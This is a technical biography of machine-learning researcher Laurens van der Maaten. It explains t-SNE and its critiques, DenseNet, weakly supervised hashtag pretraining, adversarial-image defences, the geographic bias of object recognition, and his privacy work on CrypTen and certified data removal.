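# Laurens van der Maaten: a professional biography

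## University years and the invention of t-SNE, 2005 to 2014

Laurens van der Maaten is a Dutch machine-learning researcher who invented t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) with Geoffrey Hinton. The method displays high-dimensional data as a two- or three-dimensional map. He was later technical co-lead of Meta's Llama 3 language models. On his website CV, he lists his current position as member of technical staff at Anthropic.

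A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "cat". Training adjusts the parameters, usually in many small steps, until the outputs on a collection of examples are close to the correct ones. A neural network is a model made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the results to the next layer. An embedding represents items as points in space, placed so that similar items are close together. That space often has hundreds of dimensions, which a computer can handle easily but a person can't visualize.

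### Education and university posts

According to the biography in his doctoral thesis, *Feature Extraction from Visual Data* (2009), van der Maaten received an M.Sc. from Maastricht University in 2005 with a study of how to identify writers automatically from their handwriting. He stayed on as a doctoral student under Eric Postma and Jaap van den Herik, on a cultural heritage project funded by the Dutch research council NWO, and worked with the state archaeology service. In 2008 he spent six months in Hinton's laboratory at the University of Toronto. He moved to Tilburg University that year and defended his thesis there on 23 June 2009. In the preface he thanks Hinton for teaching him never to drop an idea, "even if it takes 17 years to get it right", until he fully understands why it is wrong.

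The later posts are harder to date. According to his thesis, he accepted a postdoctoral position at Delft University of Technology in 2009. His website also lists, without years, a postdoc with Lawrence Saul at the University of California, San Diego, a visit to Maja Pantic's laboratory at Imperial College London, and an assistant professorship with tenure at Delft. The two postdocs seem to have overlapped, since *Texton-Based Analysis of Paintings*, which he wrote with Postma, gives both San Diego and Delft as his address. The Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study, where he held a fellowship from February to April 2013, still lists him as a postdoc at Delft. If that title was current, he became an assistant professor in 2013 or later.

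Van der Maaten worked on the analysis of paintings throughout these years. He tested the methods in his thesis on works by Van Gogh and his contemporaries. At NIAS, he wrote an algorithm that analyses X-rays of canvases thread by thread and tried it on three alleged Poussins.

The thesis is about two obstacles in computer vision. First, an object's pixel values change drastically when the light or the viewpoint changes. Second, an image with thousands of pixels has thousands of dimensions, and statistical methods work badly with that many. Dimensionality reduction addresses the second obstacle by replacing each image's long list of numbers with a short one.

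Many such techniques already existed. *Dimensionality Reduction*, by van der Maaten, Postma and van den Herik, compared the newer nonlinear ones with principal component analysis (PCA), the classical linear technique, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The nonlinear techniques did well on selected artificial problems but did not beat PCA on real ones. In his thesis, van der Maaten attributed this partly to the use of convex cost functions. A computer can reliably find the lowest point of a convex function because the search cannot get stuck in a higher low point, but several techniques achieved convexity by using cost functions that measured the wrong thing. The cost function in t-SNE is not convex, so the computer may not find its lowest point.

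### How t-SNE works

t-SNE built on stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE). *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding* (Hinton and Roweis, 2002) replaced distances between points with probabilities that the points are neighbours. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) keeps that idea, and its method has four steps.

First, it turns distances in the original data into similarities. Centre a bell-shaped Gaussian curve on data point i, and imagine a lottery in which every other point holds tickets in proportion to the height of the curve where it lies. The similarity of j to i is the chance that j wins:

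p(j|i) = exp(−rᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(−rᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here rᵢⱼ is the distance between the two points in the original space and σᵢ is the width of the curve around i. The user controls the widths through one number, the perplexity, which is 2 raised to the entropy (in bits) of the probabilities around a point. Perplexity works as a smooth count of neighbours. If 30 points shared the probability equally, the perplexity would be 30. Typical values lie between 5 and 50. For each point, the program searches for the width that gives the chosen perplexity, so the curve is narrow where data are dense and wide where they are sparse.

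Averaging the two directions gives one number per pair, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points. As a result, even a remote point's similarities add up to at least 1/(2n), so its position on the map always affects the measure of how well the map fits the data.

The second step defines similarity on the map. If dᵢⱼ is the distance between two map points, their unnormalised similarity is 1/(1 + dᵢⱼ²), which has the form of a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom. Dividing this by the sum of the similarities over all pairs gives qᵢⱼ.

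Third comes a cost, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the map similarities q match the data similarities p:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The objective penalizes placing near neighbours too far apart more heavily than placing distant points too close together. A pair with p = 0.01 and q = 0.001, close in the data but too far apart on the map, adds about 0.023. If the two numbers are swapped, the pair's own term is slightly negative, and the only penalty is indirect, because the similarity assigned to that pair is unavailable to other pairs.

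The last step uses gradient descent to lower the cost, C. The map points start in a tiny random cloud, and each round shifts them slightly in the direction that reduces C fastest. The points move as if a spring joined every pair, pulling them together if q is smaller than p and pushing them apart if q is larger. Van der Maaten and Hinton ran 1,000 rounds and multiplied all the p values by 4 for the first 50. This "early exaggeration" makes the clusters tight and leaves empty space between them, so that they can still move past one another. Because the cost is not convex, two runs from different random starts can end in different maps.

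### The crowding problem

t-SNE differs from the SNE of 2002 in two ways. The smaller change is the symmetric cost, with one probability per pair, which came from a 2007 paper by Hinton with James Cook, Ilya Sutskever and Andriy Mnih. The larger change is the use of a Student-t formula on the map in place of SNE's Gaussian, exp(−d²). This was meant to fix a problem described in the 2008 paper as the crowding problem.

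If data fill a ten-dimensional space evenly, volume grows with the tenth power of the radius, so for every point within distance 1 of a centre there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 points between distances 1 and 2. On a flat map, area grows only with the square of the radius, so the ring between 1 and 2 has room for only three times as many points as the disc inside it. If the map shows near neighbours at the right distance, it has to place moderately distant points much too far out. In SNE, each of these points then exerts a weak pull inwards, and there are so many that together they crush the map towards its centre and close the gaps between natural clusters.

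The Student-t formula falls off far more slowly than the Gaussian. The distances at which the two give the same unnormalised similarity make the difference plain:

| Similarity | Distance under exp(−d²) | Distance under 1/(1 + d²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 9.9 |

Close neighbours hardly move, but a pair with similarity 0.01 sits about 2.1 apart under SNE's formula and about 9.9 apart under t-SNE's. A disc of the larger radius has more than twenty times the area, so moderately different points can spread out without being pulled back together. Normalisation changes the actual distances on a given map, but the contrast between the two formulas remains. Similarity also falls more slowly with distance in t-SNE, which leaves some attraction between two halves of a cluster that drifted apart early on. t-SNE therefore did not need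 the carefully tuned random noise that SNE needed to escape bad solutions.

### The comparisons of 2008

Van der Maaten and Hinton compared t-SNE with seven other techniques on five datasets. The other techniques were Sammon mapping, Isomap, locally linear embedding, curvilinear components analysis, maximum variance unfolding, Laplacian eigenmaps and SNE. The datasets were handwritten digits, photographs of faces, photographs of objects on a turntable, word features and Netflix film ratings.

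t-SNE separated 6,000 digits into their ten classes almost perfectly, without access to the labels. Sammon mapping produced a ball in which only the 0s, 1s and 7s stood somewhat apart, and Isomap and locally linear embedding left large overlaps between classes. The turntable pictures showed 20 objects from 72 angles each, and for many objects t-SNE recovered the rotation as a closed loop. It aligned the loops of four similar toy cars by orientation but did not clearly separate them. In the face data, t-SNE split the pictures of some of the 40 people into two clusters, usually because the person had turned their head or put on glasses.

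Most of this evidence is visual, with readers judging the maps by their coloured dots, but a numerical comparison supports it. A classifier that gives each digit the label of its nearest neighbour had an error rate of 5.75% on the original 784 pixel values and 5.13% on the two map coordinates. The map came from a variant of t-SNE that used all 60,000 digits to compute the similarities between the 6,000 displayed. It had therefore kept the neighbourhoods that matter for telling digits apart. However, all five datasets had known classes, and comparisons on such data favour methods that separate groups. They could not show what t-SNE does with data that have no strong groups, which later critics examined.

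### Triplets, prizes and a faster algorithm

The field was small, and van der Maaten worked with people who had developed rival methods. Saul, his supervisor in San Diego, had helped to invent both locally linear embedding and maximum variance unfolding. Kilian Weinberger was the first author on maximum variance unfolding. He and van der Maaten published stochastic triplet embedding in 2012 and later worked together on the image-recognition network DenseNet. Triplet embedding makes a map without any measured distances. Its input is a list of judgements of the form "A is more like B than like C", which people can often make even when they can't quantify the similarity. The method places the points so that the map agrees with as many of these judgements as possible.

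Van der Maaten's website lists two prizes from before his move to industry: the SNN Machine Learning Award 2012 and first place in the Merck Visualization Challenge on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. His old Delft staff page lists interests beyond embeddings, including object tracking, texture modelling and the analysis of paintings.

t-SNE meanwhile had a practical defect. Every map point exerts a force on every other, so the work grows with the square of the number of points, and beyond a few thousand it became too slow. The remedy of van der Maaten (2014), in *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms*, came partly from astronomy, where simulations of galaxies face the same sum over all pairs.

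The attractive forces are easier to compute because a data point has noticeable similarity only to its near neighbours. The program uses a search tree to find a number of neighbours equal to three times the perplexity, and sets all other similarities to zero. For the repulsive forces it uses the Barnes-Hut algorithm, which divides the map into four squares, each of these into four more, and so on until no square holds more than one point. When the program computes the force on a point, it treats any square that is small and far enough away as a single body at the square's centre of mass. Three points in such a square need only one calculation, and the result is multiplied by three. The work then grows as N log N rather than N². For 70,000 points, N² is 4.9 billion and N log₂ N is about 1.1 million.

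On a laptop, the new version mapped all 70,000 digits in 751 seconds, while the original would have taken many days. It mapped more than 1.1 million fragments of recorded speech in under four hours. The quality, again measured by nearest-neighbour errors, was practically the same wherever van der Maaten could compare the two versions. A second scheme, which groups points on both sides of each interaction, should have been even faster, but the extra bookkeeping cancelled the gain. The approximation has no guaranteed bound on its error. He thought this was acceptable because the cost function did not guarantee the best map anyway.

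### Misreading the maps

Biologists adopted t-SNE in large numbers once it became cheap to measure the activity of some 20,000 genes in a sample. In the 2023 Super Data Science Podcast interview *Big A.I. R&D Risks Reap Big Societal Rewards*, the host counted over 35,000 citations of the 2008 paper. Van der Maaten said that he could not understand most of the papers that cite it. He described a typical good use, in which a researcher maps the data, sees two clusters, and discovers a fault in the experiment because one cluster holds Monday's measurements and the other Tuesday's.

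The distance between two clusters on a t-SNE map means little, because points in different clusters have similarities near zero whether they are far apart or extremely far apart, and the difference barely affects the objective function. The size of a cluster also means little, because t-SNE fits the width σᵢ to the local density, which evens out tight and loose groups. Despite warnings, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, a 2025 review, found it common to read meaning into distances between clusters on maps that do not preserve them. The review also supports using t-SNE to identify clusters, citing evidence that t-SNE and its newer competitor UMAP are the best choices for this task and that PCA is a poor one.

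Later theoretical work has made the objection more precise. Earlier proofs supported t-SNE by showing that if the data fall into well-separated round clusters, the map will show them. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the map can also show such clusters when the data do not contain them. Their argument rests on a property of the Gaussian formula. Adding the same constant to every squared distance in the data shrinks each exponential around a given point by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the similarities and the map stay the same.

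Suppose points in the same group are a distance of 1 apart and points in different groups are 3 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 1,000 to both squared distances makes the distances 31.64 and 31.76. The silhouette score, a standard index of cluster separation, drops from 0.67 to 0.004, yet t-SNE draws the same two clusters. Bergam and colleagues built an impostor dataset of this kind from a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and its t-SNE map was essentially indistinguishable from that of the original.

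The impostor dataset keeps the ranking of all distances, so the groups in it are faint but real. The same property can also help, because random noise spread over many dimensions adds roughly a constant to every squared distance, and t-SNE filters it out. A reader can take the islands in a map as a hint that groups exist, but cannot tell from the map how well separated those groups are in the data.

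t-SNE handles outliers less well. Bergam and colleagues proved that, for large datasets, the gap between a single point and the rest of a finished t-SNE map cannot exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest, whatever the data look like. In their tests, the gap rarely exceeded 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial records with 50 frauds, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with ordinary customers, while PCA kept most of them apart. The cause is the floor of 1/(2n) from the first step. Van der Maaten and Hinton added it to give outliers a well-determined place on the map, but it also keeps every outlier close to the other points.

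t-SNE is good at preserving neighbourhoods, but another weakness is that it does not constrain the order of neighbours within them, so a point's nearest neighbour in the data may be its fifth nearest on the map. In *Differential rank preservation manifold learning*, Han, Niu and colleagues (2026) added a term to the loss function that penalises such reordering. On the 70,000 digits, the share of neighbours at exactly the right rank was 19% higher than with plain t-SNE. They devised this measure along with the method, so it was likely to favour their version, but the original loss function does leave neighbour order unconstrained.

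Van der Maaten never claimed that t-SNE maps were completely faithful to the data. "Visualizing Data using t-SNE" (2008) states that it is "by definition impossible" to represent intrinsically high-dimensional data fully in two or three dimensions. In the 2023 interview, he repeated that t-SNE "doesn't preserve everything" but defended it as much better than PCA at capturing the key parts. These statements acknowledge that a map leaves things out, but they do not quite cover the 2025 finding that a map can also make weak structure look strong.

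Switching from t-SNE to UMAP does not easily solve the problem. Huang, Fujiwara and colleagues (2026) note in *MAPLE* that UMAP has become a method of choice in many fields alongside t-SNE. But UMAP also produced clear clusters when Bergam and colleagues ran it on their impostor cells.

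## Image recognition at Facebook AI Research: DenseNet, hashtags and robustness

Van der Maaten joined Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in New York as a research scientist in 2015. He wrote on his Delft staff page that he was still affiliated with his old group there but was not accepting new students.

Image recognition at the time relied on pictures labelled by hand. The standard collection, ImageNet, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers used it to train convolutional networks, which are neural networks that apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Van der Maaten worked on the design of these networks and on replacing the hand-made labels, and later on how the finished systems fail.

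### DenseNet

Each filter in a convolutional network produces a feature map, or channel, which is a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each place in the picture. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps. Extra layers let a network recognise more complex shapes. But in a very deep network, information about the picture can fade as it passes through the layers, and so can the training signal, which travels from the output back to the early layers.

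Residual networks (ResNets) eased this problem by adding each layer's input to its output. If Hₗ is the computation in layer l, the result is xₗ = Hₗ(xₗ₋₁) + xₗ₋₁. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, kept the shortcut but dropped the addition. In their design, DenseNet, each layer receives the separate outputs of all earlier layers in its block:

xₗ = Hₗ(x₀, x₁, …, xₗ₋₁)

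Suppose an earlier layer produced a 3 at some position and the next layer produces a 2. A ResNet adds them and passes on 5, from which later layers can't recover the original numbers, whereas DenseNet passes on both the 3 and the 2.

Because nothing gets overwritten, each layer can be very narrow. If the block starts with k₀ channels and every layer adds k new ones, layer l receives k₀ + k(l − 1) channels. With k₀ = 24 and k = 12, the first layer receives 24 channels, the second 36 and the fifth 24 + 12 × 4 = 72. Only maps of the same size can be stacked like this, so the network is divided into three or four blocks, with transition layers between them that halve the height and width of the maps. In DenseNet-BC, the most compact version, the transition layers also halve the number of channels.

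Huang and colleagues tested the design on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes:

| Network | Parameters | Error, CIFAR-10 | Error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 1,001 layers | 10.2 million | 4.62% | 22.71% |
| Wide ResNet, 28 layers | 36.5 million | 4.17% | 20.50% |
| DenseNet-BC, 100 layers | 0.8 million | 4.51% | 22.27% |
| DenseNet-BC, 190 layers | 25.6 million | 3.46% | 17.18% |

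The smaller DenseNet matched the 1,001-layer ResNet with less than a tenth of the parameters. On ImageNet, a 201-layer DenseNet with 20 million parameters had an error rate of 22.58%, similar to that of a 101-layer ResNet with more than 40 million. For this comparison, Huang and colleagues used training settings tuned for ResNets, which probably did not favor DenseNet.

Gao Huang and Zhuang Liu share first authorship of the DenseNet paper. According to a Tsinghua University news item, *Zhuang Liu from YaoClass 30 Honored with Best Paper Award at CVPR* (Sun, 2017), Liu was an undergraduate there and did the work while visiting Kilian Weinberger's group at Cornell. Huang held a joint postdoc at the two universities. Weinberger, who had already worked with van der Maaten on triplet embedding, was the last author. DenseNet was partly inspired by stochastic depth, a method that randomly skips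 layers of a ResNet during training, which showed that many of them are not needed. Huang, Liu, Weinberger and two others had developed that method; van der Maaten was not among them. The idea for DenseNet therefore seems to have grown out of the Cornell group's work, and van der Maaten's own contribution is unclear. The paper won one of the two best paper awards at CVPR 2017, a leading computer vision conference with 783 papers that year.

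ResNets were still more common, however. *DenseNets Reloaded* (Kim, Heo and Han, 2024) attributes this mainly to memory use, which grows as channels are stacked and makes the network hard to widen. The original abstract described savings in "memory and computation". The abstract of the longer version, *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which added Geoff Pleiss as an author, instead described savings in parameters and computation.

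Kim and colleagues made DenseNet wider and shallower, added more transition layers and trained it with current methods. The new training alone raised the 201-layer DenseNet's accuracy on ImageNet to 79.7%, about two points above the 2016 result, so part of its apparent weakness came from outdated training methods. Their final models beat several well-known newer designs, including Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt.

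DenseNet has also influenced transformers, the networks behind most language models. Transformers normally use the additive shortcuts of ResNets, but Heddes, Fu and colleagues argue in *DeepCrossAttention* (2025) that a plain sum dilutes useful information from individual layers. They describe several earlier transformer designs as building on DenseNet's idea. Their own design gives each layer a learned, input-dependent mixture of the earlier outputs, and it reached the same quality as a standard transformer up to three times faster. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) places DenseNet first in a line of such designs running to Kimi's Attention Residuals of 2025, which scaled to 16 billion parameters. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes its own connections as dense in the spirit of DenseNet. These designs keep the direct access to earlier layers but drop the stacking that caused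 the memory problem.

### Learning from hashtags

DenseNet still learned from hand-labelled pictures. In the Super Data Science Podcast interview, Van der Maaten said he had thought this was "a little bit silly" since he joined FAIR, because the internet was full of images with text around them that gave some idea of their content. Training on such text is a form of weak supervision, which uses labels that already come with the data and are often wrong.

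In the first large attempt, *Learning Visual Features from Large Weakly Supervised Data*, Joulin, van der Maaten and colleagues (2015) trained networks on 100 million Flickr photos and their captions. The networks produced features that were useful for a range of vision tasks, but the results on ImageNet were relatively poor. Van der Maaten and his co-workers then turned to hashtags, which tend to describe what is in a picture more directly than captions do because people often add them to make the picture easier to find.

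Some hashtags don't describe the image, such as #tbt for "throwback Thursday", and others are vague, such as #party. A few tags are also extremely common, while many informative ones are rare, so without correction the common tags would dominate training.

Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, corrected for this with square-root sampling. For common tags, they drew training examples in proportion to the square root of each tag's frequency. If one common tag appeared 10,000 times as often as another, they drew it only 100 times as often. This raised accuracy on ImageNet by 5 to 6% compared with sampling at the natural frequencies. Drawing all tags equally often worked about as well.

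The project pre-trained networks on a very large general dataset, then fine-tuned them by training them further on a smaller dataset for the task of interest. Mahajan and colleagues collected up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images with up to 17,000 different hashtags, merged synonyms such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos, and trained networks to predict each image's hashtags. They then replaced the layer that predicted hashtags with one that had an output for each ImageNet class, and continued training on ImageNet's hand-labelled photographs. One network took about 22 days to train on the 3.5 billion images with 336 graphics processors.

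The best network reached 85.4% accuracy on ImageNet, the highest figure at the time. Networks of the same family trained on ImageNet alone levelled off at about 79.6%, however large they were. The record came from training on 940 million images with only 1,500 hashtags, chosen to match the ImageNet classes, rather than on the set of 3.5 billion images. On tests with more varied classes, a larger set of hashtags worked better. Mahajan and colleagues concluded that choosing the right labels might matter at least as much as adding images.

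They also tested how much wrong labels affected the results. Replacing a random 10% of the hashtags with wrong ones reduced accuracy by less than 1%, and replacing 25% reduced it by about 2%. This supported van der Maaten's original expectation, since a network trained on a billion images could evidently tolerate a lot of noise. Hashtag pre-training did worse than ordinary ImageNet pre-training on a test that requires locating points on the human body, scoring 65.3% against 67.0%. A hashtag may indicate that a dog is in the picture but not where it is. Other groups could not repeat the experiments because they could not obtain the same images.

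The work was a collaboration between FAIR and Facebook's applied machine learning group, according to Facebook's *Advancing state of the art image recognition with deep learning on hashtags*. Van der Maaten is the last of eight authors. In the interview, he said he had spent a couple of years working out which kind of metadata to use and how to train at that scale, and that it was often harder to persuade people to work on such a risky project than to get the computers for it. He called it one of the projects he was most proud of.

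*Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) repeated the approach with newer networks and a larger collection of hashtagged images. Its best models performed on par with the state of the art on a range of tasks. The paper also warned that such models may inherit or amplify harmful associations from the tags.

In 2023, van der Maaten described large language models as "basically that same approach" applied to language at a much larger scale. Both kinds of model absorb broad knowledge from the web, and fine-tuning then brings out the part that someone needs. He added, "I didn't foresee that". Both approaches use these two stages and rely on scale, but a language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text, so it doesn't need labels, even hashtags. Before 2018, researchers already routinely pre-trained on ImageNet, and a Google team had used 300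 million weakly labelled images in 2017. The hashtag project showed that pre-training kept working with billions of images and labels that nobody had made for the purpose.

### Adversarial examples

A network could be accurate on ImageNet and still be easy to fool. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. For a classifier h and an image x, it is a second image x′ within a small chosen distance of x such that h(x′) ≠ h(x). A person often can't see the difference between the two images, but the network may label a dog as a guitar.

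Van der Maaten worked on two kinds of defence. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried to clean the image before the network received it. Chuan Guo, the first author, later became van der Maaten's main collaborator on privacy. Some of the transformations were simple, such as cropping the image or compressing it as a JPEG, but two were more elaborate. Total variation minimisation keeps a random selection of pixels and reconstructs the simplest image that fits them, which tends to smooth away small disturbances. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from a library of a million tiny patches taken from clean photographs.

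The best of these defences stopped 60% of attacks when the attacker knew the network but not the defence, and 90% when the attacker had no access to the network either. Guo and colleagues hoped that the two elaborate methods would hold off even an attacker who knew about them, because the methods were random and it was difficult to calculate how they respond to small changes. But Van der Maaten's next paper on the subject, *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018), cites research showing that an informed attacker can get around such defences by approximating the calculation.

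Xie and colleagues moved the defence inside the network. They noticed that a tiny disturbance in the pixels grows as it passes through the layers, until the feature maps show strong responses in irrelevant parts of the picture. They added blocks that take a weighted average of features elsewhere in the picture for each position, giving the most weight to similar ones, and add it to the original features. They also trained the whole network on adversarial images, a standard technique called adversarial training.

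The system correctly classified 55.7% of ImageNet pictures against an attacker with full knowledge of the network, compared with 27.9% for the best earlier method. Most of this gain came from better adversarial training. The denoising blocks added 3.2 points to the 52.5% that the same network reached without them. Accuracy fell to 42.6% under a much longer attack. An entry based on the method won the defence track of a 2018 competition with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attackers, about ten points ahead of the runner-up.

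### Household objects around the world

Van der Maaten then stopped working on adversarial examples. He said in the interview that the subject had begun to feel "a little bit artificial", that the attackers seemed to be winning, and that he had come to see natural limitations as a bigger problem. He cited *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, a 2019 study he co-authored with DeVries, Misra and others.

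DeVries and colleagues used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of everyday items from 264 homes in 54 countries, along with each household's monthly income. They removed abstract classes such as "most loved item", which left 117. They ran the photographs through five commercial systems (Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM) and one network trained on public data. Human annotators then judged whether any of a system's first five answers matched the correct label.

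All six systems did worse on pictures from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with less than $50 a month than for those with more than $3,500. The systems' average accuracy was about 15 percentage points higher for photographs from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. All six misidentified soap in a photograph from a Nepalese home as food.

DeVries and colleagues suggested two causes. Collections such as ImageNet contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia. Their makers also usually found the images by searching in English, and searching for the same thing in Hindi brings up visibly different pictures. A later analysis, *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), fits this explanation. Roofs and toilet paper were among the items that differed most between poor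 and rich homes. The roofs were often of a different type, and the toilet paper appeared in different colours and against different backgrounds.

Some of the gap may come from the test itself. Dollar Street labels certain items by their use, so a "refrigerator" in a poor home may be a pot that keeps things cool, and the answer "pot" is not obviously wrong. All the annotators were in the United States. DeVries and colleagues thought this made little difference, but they inspected examples rather than measuring the effect.

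### Natural variation against deliberate attacks

Van der Maaten argued from this study that he did not need an adversary to break the systems of the time: "I just had to fly to another country." This is convincing as a claim about how often systems fail. Six systems failed to recognize the soap in Nepal although nobody was trying to fool them, and failures like this affect ordinary users every day. The usual laboratory attack is also narrow, because it assumes that the attacker can change every pixel but only by a small amount. A real attacker can crop the picture, cover part of it or take another one.

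The case for continuing adversarial research is that attackers look for the inputs on which a system fails, so good average accuracy offers little protection against them. Adding more photographs from Burkina Faso to the training data would probably not stop someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter. Facebook had this problem itself, and Facebook AI listed both of van der Maaten's defence papers under research meant to keep people safe on its platforms, next to work on misinformation and tampering. The attackers were winning, which was a good reason for one researcher to try something else, but it also meant that the problem remained unsolved.

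Xie and colleagues argued that adversarial examples also matter scientifically, because they show that networks compute very differently from human brains. This is close to van der Maaten's concern that the models had not captured the natural variation of the world, and a network can have both problems. Others have continued the work on defences. *First line of defense* (2024) takes up the idea of noise in the feature maps and reports that using more and larger filters in only the first layer of a network makes it more resistant to attacks.

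## Privacy research with Chuan Guo and Awni Hannun

From 2019, van der Maaten published a series of papers on the privacy of training data. His main collaborators were Chuan Guo, with whom he had already written on adversarial images, and Awni Hannun, a speech-recognition researcher at FAIR.

Van der Maaten and his co-authors worked on three privacy problems, with a different method for each. All three can arise when hospitals train a model together on their patients' records. The patients may not want one hospital to see another's records during training. One patient may later ask for her record to be deleted, along with whatever the model learned from it. And all the patients may worry that someone who gets hold of the finished model could work out what their records contained.

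According to his website, Guo completed his doctorate at Cornell in 2020 under Kilian Weinberger and Karthik Sridharan, then worked at FAIR. Weinberger had known van der Maaten since they worked together on triplet embedding, and probably introduced him to Guo. The website lists ten papers that Guo and van der Maaten wrote together between 2018 and 2024. It still gives Meta as Guo's employer, but *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) lists its authors' affiliation as OpenAI. The Guo on that paper is very likely the same person, since one of its co-authors, Yaodong Yu, had worked with him on private image models. The paper is about training language models to follow their operator's rules when a user or a web page tries to override them.

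Hannun earned his doctorate at Stanford under Andrew Ng and led the Deep Speech projects at Baidu before he joined FAIR, where he and van der Maaten were colleagues. He later moved to Zoom, which a speaker biography on the conference site Underline lists as his employer. As of May 2024, his Stanford page listed him in Apple's machine learning research group. His Hugging Face profile still listed Apple among his organisations in June 2026, but that does not establish that he works there.

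### Computing on hidden data

CrypTen is a software library for secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a result together without showing each other their data. Knott, Sengupta and colleagues (*CrypTen*, 2021) modelled it closely on the machine-learning library PyTorch, so that a developer could ideally convert a program by changing one line. The podcast's biography of van der Maaten describes him as CrypTen's lead developer. Brian Knott is the paper's first author, and Hannun and van der Maaten are the last two.

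In the Super Data Science Podcast interview, van der Maaten explained the method with small numbers. The host has the number 12 and wants to keep it private. He draws a random number, 7, gives it to van der Maaten, and keeps 12 − 7 = 5. The 7 and the 5 are called shares. A second number, 6, is split into shares of 3 and 3. To add the two numbers, van der Maaten adds his shares, 7 + 3 = 10, and the host adds his, 5 + 3 = 8. Together they have 18, which is 12 + 6, and van der Maaten has never seen the 12 or the 6.

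With numbers this small, a share can reveal something about the secret. If shares were always positive, a share of 7 would show that the secret is more than 7. CrypTen therefore draws shares uniformly from 2⁶⁴ values that wrap around like a clock. On a clock with 100 positions, 12 might split into 57 and 55, because their sum, 112, wraps around to 12. A single share is equally likely to be at any position, whatever the secret is, so it reveals nothing about the secret on its own.

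Multiplication needs outside help. A trusted third party picks random numbers a and b, computes c = ab, and hands out shares of all three. Suppose the secrets are x = 12 and y = 6, and the random numbers are a = 4, b = 5 and c = 20. The parties compute and reveal x − a = 8 and y − b = 1, which tells them nothing because they don't know a or b. They then use

xy = c + (x − a)b + a(y − b) + (x − a)(y − b) = 20 + 40 + 4 + 8 = 72

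Every term is either public or a public number times a shared one, so each party can compute its own share of the answer. Most of a neural network consists of additions and multiplications, and CrypTen also uses these to approximate functions such as exponentials. Comparisons are harder because, to find out whether a hidden number is negative, the parties have to convert their shares into shares of its individual bits and back again.

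Knott and colleagues proved that the data stay hidden even if all parties but one pool what they know. The proof assumes that the parties are "semi-honest", meaning they follow the protocol but may try to learn from the messages they receive, so it does not cover a party that sends false messages. The third party must also be trustworthy, since anyone who knew that a was 4 could add it to the public 8 and recover the 12.

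CrypTen's main drawback is its speed. With two parties, each using its own graphics processor, it judged the sentiment of a restaurant review in 0.03 seconds and classified a photograph in 2.49 seconds with an 18-layer ResNet. A vision transformer took 8.47 seconds. Speech recognition ran faster than real time. Van der Maaten put the overhead at around a hundredfold in the interview, but Knott and colleagues had measured roughly 300 to 1,000 times on the text and speech tasks. The tests also ran all parties on a single machine, where messages travel faster than they would between two hospitals.

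Some of this slowness comes from the secrecy itself. An ordinary program processes the word "delicious" by looking up one row in a table of 519,820 words. CrypTen has to multiply through the entire table, because choosing a row would reveal the word. Van der Maaten conceded that nobody could train a model like Llama 2 this way, but he argued that CrypTen should be compared with not doing the work at all, since the owners of the data would otherwise refuse to pool them. That is a good argument for two drug companies with modest models, but it is weaker where a contract or a trusted intermediary would be enough.

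CrypTen hides the inputs of a computation but not its result. If the hospitals publish the model they have trained, it may still reveal information about their patients. Knott and colleagues suggested adding differential privacy to address this risk.

### Deleting a record from a trained model

Deleting a record from a database does not delete what a model has learned from it. The owner can retrain the model without the record, but this takes a lot of computation if deletion requests keep arriving. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019), Guo, Goldstein, Hannun and van der Maaten looked for a faster procedure that would produce a model indistinguishable from a retrained one.

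Training usually involves some randomness, so a training method A applied to a dataset D can produce many different models, each with some probability. Let M be the removal procedure, x the record to delete, and T any set of possible models. M achieves ε-certified removal if, for every D, x and T,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D without x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

The numerator is the probability of ending up with a model in T after training on everything and then removing x. The denominator is the same probability after training without x. For ε = 0.1, the ratio must lie between about 0.905 and 1.105. If retraining without x would produce a model in T 20% of the time, removal has to produce one between 18.1% and 22.1% of the time. Someone who inspects the model then learns very little about whether x was in the data. A looser definition allows the bound to fail with a small probability δ.

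Removing a record's influence takes more than bringing the model's parameters close to those of a model retrained without it. Guo and colleagues describe a model in which one weight is exactly zero unless a particular record was in the training data. If removal leaves that weight at, say, 0.0001, the model is extremely close to the retrained one, but the nonzero weight still reveals that the record was used.

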